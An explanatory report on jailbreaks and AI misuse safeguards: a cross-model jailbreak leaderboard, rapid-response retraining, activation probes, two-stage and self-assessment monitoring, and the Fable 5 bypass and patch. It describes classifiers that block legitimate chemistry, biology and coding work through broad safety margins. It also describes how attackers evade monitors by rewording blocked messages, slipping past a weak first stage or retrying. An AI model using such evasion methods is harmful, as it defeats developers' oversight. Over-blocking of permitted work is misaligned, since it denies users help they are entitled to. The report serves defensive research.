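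In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that automated attacks had succeeded against leading classifiers, and it recommended that developers monitor for suspicious patterns across many interactions. Hours of human effort are a poor measure of robustness against attackers who can automate their work. Monitoring across interactions could help because it can use evidence from repeated attempts, including failed ones. Like account monitoring, it needs records that link those attempts and raises privacy concerns.

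### The same attacks on four companies' models

Bounties run by different companies are hard to compare because the questions, participants and grading differ. In July 2026, the research non-profit FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which tested the same attacks on flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI.

The team combined 67 common jailbreaking techniques in 1,500 ways. Software generated 1,000 of the combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer designed the other 500. The team eliminated weak combinations in early rounds and tested the rest on 72 harmful requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one area.

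The table shows how many universal jailbreaks the team found and how much the team estimates an attacker would spend to find one using the same tools and random search.

| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
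| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The red teamer's experience made a large difference. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert combinations were universal jailbreaks, about 12 times the rate for random combinations (6.3%). Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46% of the expert combinations were universal jailbreaks, about 26 times the random rate (1.8%).

However, the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more effectively. Random and expert combinations generally worked best in the same subject areas. For these two models, a low-effort random search would have been enough for a developer to locate the main problems.

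The zeros for the other two models are less conclusive. If 0.3% of all possible combinations worked against a model, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would be at least 300,000 working jailbreaks. The expert's failure makes such a high number less likely. But the team left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can be the most effective kind against strong safeguards.

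Grading errors probably made the counts too low. In a sample checked by people, the automated graders counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. If they missed that share throughout, a jailbreak that always worked would score about 76% on average, barely enough to count as universal. The team found similar error rates for Grok and Gemini, so grading errors probably don't explain the large differences between models. The graders did not check whether the instructions were accurate, so the results don't show how much the answers would help an attacker.

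In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI describes its ranking as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The reported costs apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating the cost of a real attack.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the classifiers. Timm and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI had spent more than a year improving several layers of protection, which may explain why their models did better. But the models also differ in their refusal training and other safeguards. To measure that effect, a developer would have to run the same attacks with the classifiers on and off.

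The test also contained only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have received a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced an index that also measures whether models answer harmless requests. The index combines four public tests with a new one that uses common jailbreaking techniques.

*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its safety tests, covers more recent models. In results from November 2026, a single jailbreak attempt had a 5.7% chance of obtaining help with chemical weapons from Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance from GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have about a 69% chance of at least one success against Gemini and a 25% chance against GPT. These figures can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's, because one successful attempt is a much weaker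 result than a universal jailbreak.

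## Repairing a gap and what the repair costs

When red teamers find an attack that works, the developer needs to add training examples if the data lacked similar attacks, use a more capable classifier if the current one can't recognize the attack, or show the classifier more of the exchange if it saw too little. Most of these repairs use extra computation, block some harmless requests, or both.

### Adding examples of a new attack

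In rapid response, a developer watches for new jailbreaks and trains the classifier to block them soon after they appear, rather than trying to block every jailbreak in advance. Peng and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Rapid Response*, using a benchmark they built. Since a developer may have seen only a few examples of a new attack, a language model first writes many variations on them, a step called proliferation, and the developer then fine-tunes a classifier on the variations.

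Rapid response substantially reduced the success of both the attacks in the training examples and unfamiliar variants, but modestly increased refusals of harmless questions. Peng and colleagues found that proliferation, which means generating similar attacks from observed ones, was important for covering new variants when examples were scarce. By May 2025, rapid response was among the safeguards Anthropic assessed for effectiveness before releasing a model.

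How long such a repair lasts depends on how fast attacks change. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) arranged 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones by date, from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's prompts missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Weekly retraining reduced the miss rate over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The retraining used the detector's own predictions as labels, which worked as well as human labelling.

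Self-labelling fails when an attack is completely new. If the detector scores the attack as harmless, it enters the training set with that label, and retraining can reinforce the mistake. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second detector that separates the suspected jailbreak from the question in the prompt, attaches the jailbreak to other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. This detector missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector, but it caught some machine-generated attacks that the retrained one had missed.

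Real attackers may be harder to keep up with than those in the study. The team sampled many of its jailbreaks by popularity from a public website, so the same jailbreak could turn up month after month. It also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, but someone who tests a classifier repeatedly and rewrites whatever it catches can change an attack in an afternoon.

Other evidence suggests that a repair protects against some related attacks better than others. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) describes a defence that learns to recognise the basic operations that make up attacks. In one test, it kept the success rate of every unfamiliar attack method below 10%. But further training on operations from two of the known methods gave strong protection against unfamiliar attacks, while training on operations from two others helped less. A developer therefore can't assume that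 a patch for one attack will stop related ones, and has to test each family of attacks.

### Reading the guarded model's activations

The obvious repair for a capability gap is a larger classifier, but the developer has to run it on every message. Sharma and colleagues' 2025 system added about 23% to the computation needed to run the guarded model. Probes avoid most of this extra computation because they reuse the guarded model's own processing of the text.

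As a language model works through a conversation, it represents each token as long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results. Cunningham and colleagues trained one to estimate the probability of harm at each token $t$:

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ contains the activations at that token from every layer of the model, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The team estimates that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

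A single odd token can produce a high score, so during training the team averages the scores over 16 consecutive tokens. It also gives some tokens more influence on the loss than others. If $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score before conversion to a probability, the weight of token $t$ is

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

Tokens that the probe already scores as harmful therefore count most. In a harmful answer, scoring the innocuous opening sentences as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss. In a harmless answer, one confident false alarm dominates the loss, which suits a system that stops the answer at the first alarm. The probe caught the most attacks when the team used both averaging and weighting, and when the probe used all the layers.

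Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red teamers whose work they had not used for training. With every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the probe stopped more attacks than a very small separate classifier and nearly as many as one built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It needed only a quarter of the training data, and more did not improve it. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

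The probe and the separate classifiers also make different mistakes, probably because they use different evidence. A separate classifier has to interpret the text itself, while a probe uses the guarded model's interpretation, which may include the meaning of text that a smaller model can't follow. But developers can adjust all of a separate classifier's parameters to the task, whereas a linear probe can only weigh signals already in the activations.

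Such differences make it useful to combine classifiers. If two classifiers each miss 5% of attacks and their errors are unrelated, only 0.25% of attacks get past both, but if they always miss the same attacks, the second adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues ranked the red teamers' exchanges by each classifier's score and found that the rankings from the probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less than those from the two separate classifiers. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than combining the two separate classifiers. The team chose the best weighting for each pair on the test data, which slightly overstates the results, though equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

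Access to the guarded model's activations can let a probe turn a capability gap into a training gap, which is easier to close, but the probe still needs suitable training examples, as the cipher experiments by Youstra and colleagues showed. A probe does not help with a view limit if the missing evidence is in another conversation, because the guarded model hasn't seen that evidence either.

### Screening everything and checking a little

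A two-stage system saves computation by running a strong classifier only on exchanges that a lightweight first classifier has flagged. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but does not block the user, so the developer can set a low threshold there.

In the first two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first classifier cost about a third as much per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second costs one unit per exchange, the average cost is

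$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

The first stage accounts for about 77% of this total, so replacing it with a probe that uses almost no compute would remove most of the total. Making the second stage more efficient would save little compute by comparison.

The team did this in its production system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for those exchanges weights the probe's score at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The table compares this system with the three earlier designs.

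| System | Computation, relative to separate classifiers | Real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 8.8 |
| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The reduction in computation is the clearest result. The production system needs about one-fortieth of the computation the exchange classifier needs, and one-eighth of what the earlier two-stage system needs. Some of the saving came from updating the second-stage classifier rather than from having two stages. The update alone provided a threefold reduction, out of the 5.4-fold reduction between the exchange classifier and the first two-stage system.

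In a month-long trial that ended on 1 January 2026, the production system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. This is far below the 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues reported, but slightly above the rates for the two previous designs. The systems ran at different times and guarded different models, so small differences between them may mean little. The figures also include correct refusals of harmful requests, so they are not false-positive rates.

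There is less evidence on robustness. Red teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, after 30 hours. Because they found only one, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.1 to 28 per million attempts, so the production system could be either more or less robust than its predecessors. The team appears to have made the safeguard much cheaper without any visible loss of protection.

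The first stage of a two-stage system is a weak point. In experiments by Majhi and colleagues, most unfamiliar attacks never reached the stronger model. Cunningham and colleagues set the first-stage threshold in their earlier two-stage system so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks in their internal collections. This protects against similar attacks, but not necessarily against a new class. A developer should measure what share of each held-out attack family the first stage sends to the second, since the second stage cannot catch attacks it never receives.

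### Asking the model to assess its own conversation

Besides using a probe to read the guarded model's activations, a developer can ask the model itself to assess a conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short hidden instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the user made a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involved and whether Claude refused. It also assigns a priority for human review and gives a one-sentence explanation.

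This takes little computation because the computer still has its calculations on the conversation in memory, so the model only has to process the instruction and write a few tokens. A Chinese news report on the system, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the added computation at less than 2%.

With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of potentially harmful conversations and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with a stronger classifier that worked from written instructions, so a harmful conversation that neither model flagged does not count as a miss. The two may well miss the same conversations, because Anthropic trained Claude to reproduce assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. To estimate how much harm self-assessment misses, human reviewers would need to check a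 random sample of conversations, including some that neither model flagged.

The results are also relevant to whether a gap comes from the training data or from the model's capability. Across four models, detection at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. When Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, detection of the missing category barely fell. A strong model seems to need few examples of a particular harm because it has already learned what makes a request harmful. But the removal tests only left out kinds of harm, and a new way of disguising a familiar harm might be harder to detect.

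Self-assessment works poorly as a live defence. In Anthropic's test, it lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. 凤凰网 explains that a blocked attacker learns which message caused the block and can keep rewording it. Any text that misled the model into answering may also mislead its assessment, because that text is still in its context.

Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background, where a flag can start a review but doesn't block a response. Each night, software groups the flags by customer and sends accounts with several serious ones to a safety team. In one case, the flags led to one customer responsible for more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US clearing house for such cases. A false-positive rate of 1% is tolerable for starting reviews but would be far too high for automatic blocking, since it is 20 times the share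 of traffic that the production classifiers refuse.

### False positives in specialist fields

The 2025 system by Sharma and colleagues only slightly increased refusals on ordinary traffic but wrongly blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA. If a chemist asked ten such questions and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block would be $1 - 0.74^{10}$, or about 95%.

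Claude Fable 5 shows the same problem on a larger scale. When Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, it deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says it was much larger than in any previous launch. With this margin, a jailbreak that moves the boundary slightly will usually reach only low-risk help. But everyone whose work falls inside the margin loses access. Within days of the launch, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged complaints from many users that the safeguards were too broad.

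Blocked requests go to a less capable Claude model, so users still get an answer. According to Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, Anthropic's early data showed this happening in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Developers objected that the average does not show which requests are affected, and test results support them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or sent them to Claude Opus 4.8. On one programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

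Anthropic at first blocked almost everything in biology. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August 2026, after consulting experts, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, generated new training data from it and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%, with most of the drop in everyday health questions, education and clinical work.

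Some of those fallbacks probably happened because training had not taught the classifier to recognise legitimate questions. But Anthropic also changed what it wanted the classifier to allow, so the 85% reflects both more accurate classification and a more permissive policy. The company says it checked that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful requests, but it published no detection rates from before and after the change. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the repair weakened protection.

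Professional research in virology, toxicology and molecular design remains blocked. Anthropic gives the example of vaccine makers, who may have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. A better classifier won't help when the text alone can't show the purpose, so Anthropic plans to give verified researchers access.

### The Fable 5 suspension and patch

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to it for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order also covered Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

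The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The model found a few vulnerabilities this way and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could also produce the demonstration.

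At least one outside security expert, Katie Moussouris, agreed that the behaviour was ordinary defensive work. Willison (2026) quotes an article in *The Atlantic* in which she calls it "the model working as intended". The government published no technical assessment with the order, so most public evidence about the bypass's severity comes from the company that wanted the order lifted.

The case is difficult for a classifier because the same request can be permitted or blocked under Anthropic's policy, depending on which flaws the code contains and what other models can do. The policy permits fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities but blocks finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. A classifier can look for the flaws in the code, but it can't determine from the conversation what other models can do. Those models also improve, so an example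 labelled "harmful" in June may need to be relabelled "harmless" by December.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier trained to block the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks "the specific technique" in over 99% of cases, and that the very small fraction that gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that users see a notice when the system sends their request to Opus 4.8 instead.

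The 99% figure shows that Anthropic could quickly teach a classifier to block a known technique. It does not measure how well the classifier blocks variants. The company did not publish the number of attempts behind the figure or say whether the test prompts differed from the training examples. Even for the original technique, a small failure rate matters if attackers can retry. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 tries.

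The classifier probably learned a broader pattern than the wording in the Amazon report, because memorising that wording would not explain the extra false positives on routine debugging. It should therefore stop some close variants as well. But the pattern may be little more than code repair that touches on security, in which case the classifier blocks legitimate programming requests along with the variants. A variant that presents the same work as a different kind of task could still get through.

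Later tests don't settle the question. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in July 2026, but a narrow variant of the Amazon technique would not have counted as universal. Anthropic also reports that government researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the patch and considered both extraordinarily strong, but that assessment doesn't include a success rate for variants.

Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale that scores a jailbreak partly on its breadth, meaning how many distinct targets and tasks it works on. A developer could also test a patch for breadth. People who had not seen the new training examples would write variants of the attack, and programmers would supply ordinary requests to fix similar code. If the new classifier caught clearly more variants than the old one at the same false-positive rate, it would have learned to distinguish the attack from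 ordinary requests. Otherwise, the patch would have achieved little more than lowering the old classifier's threshold.
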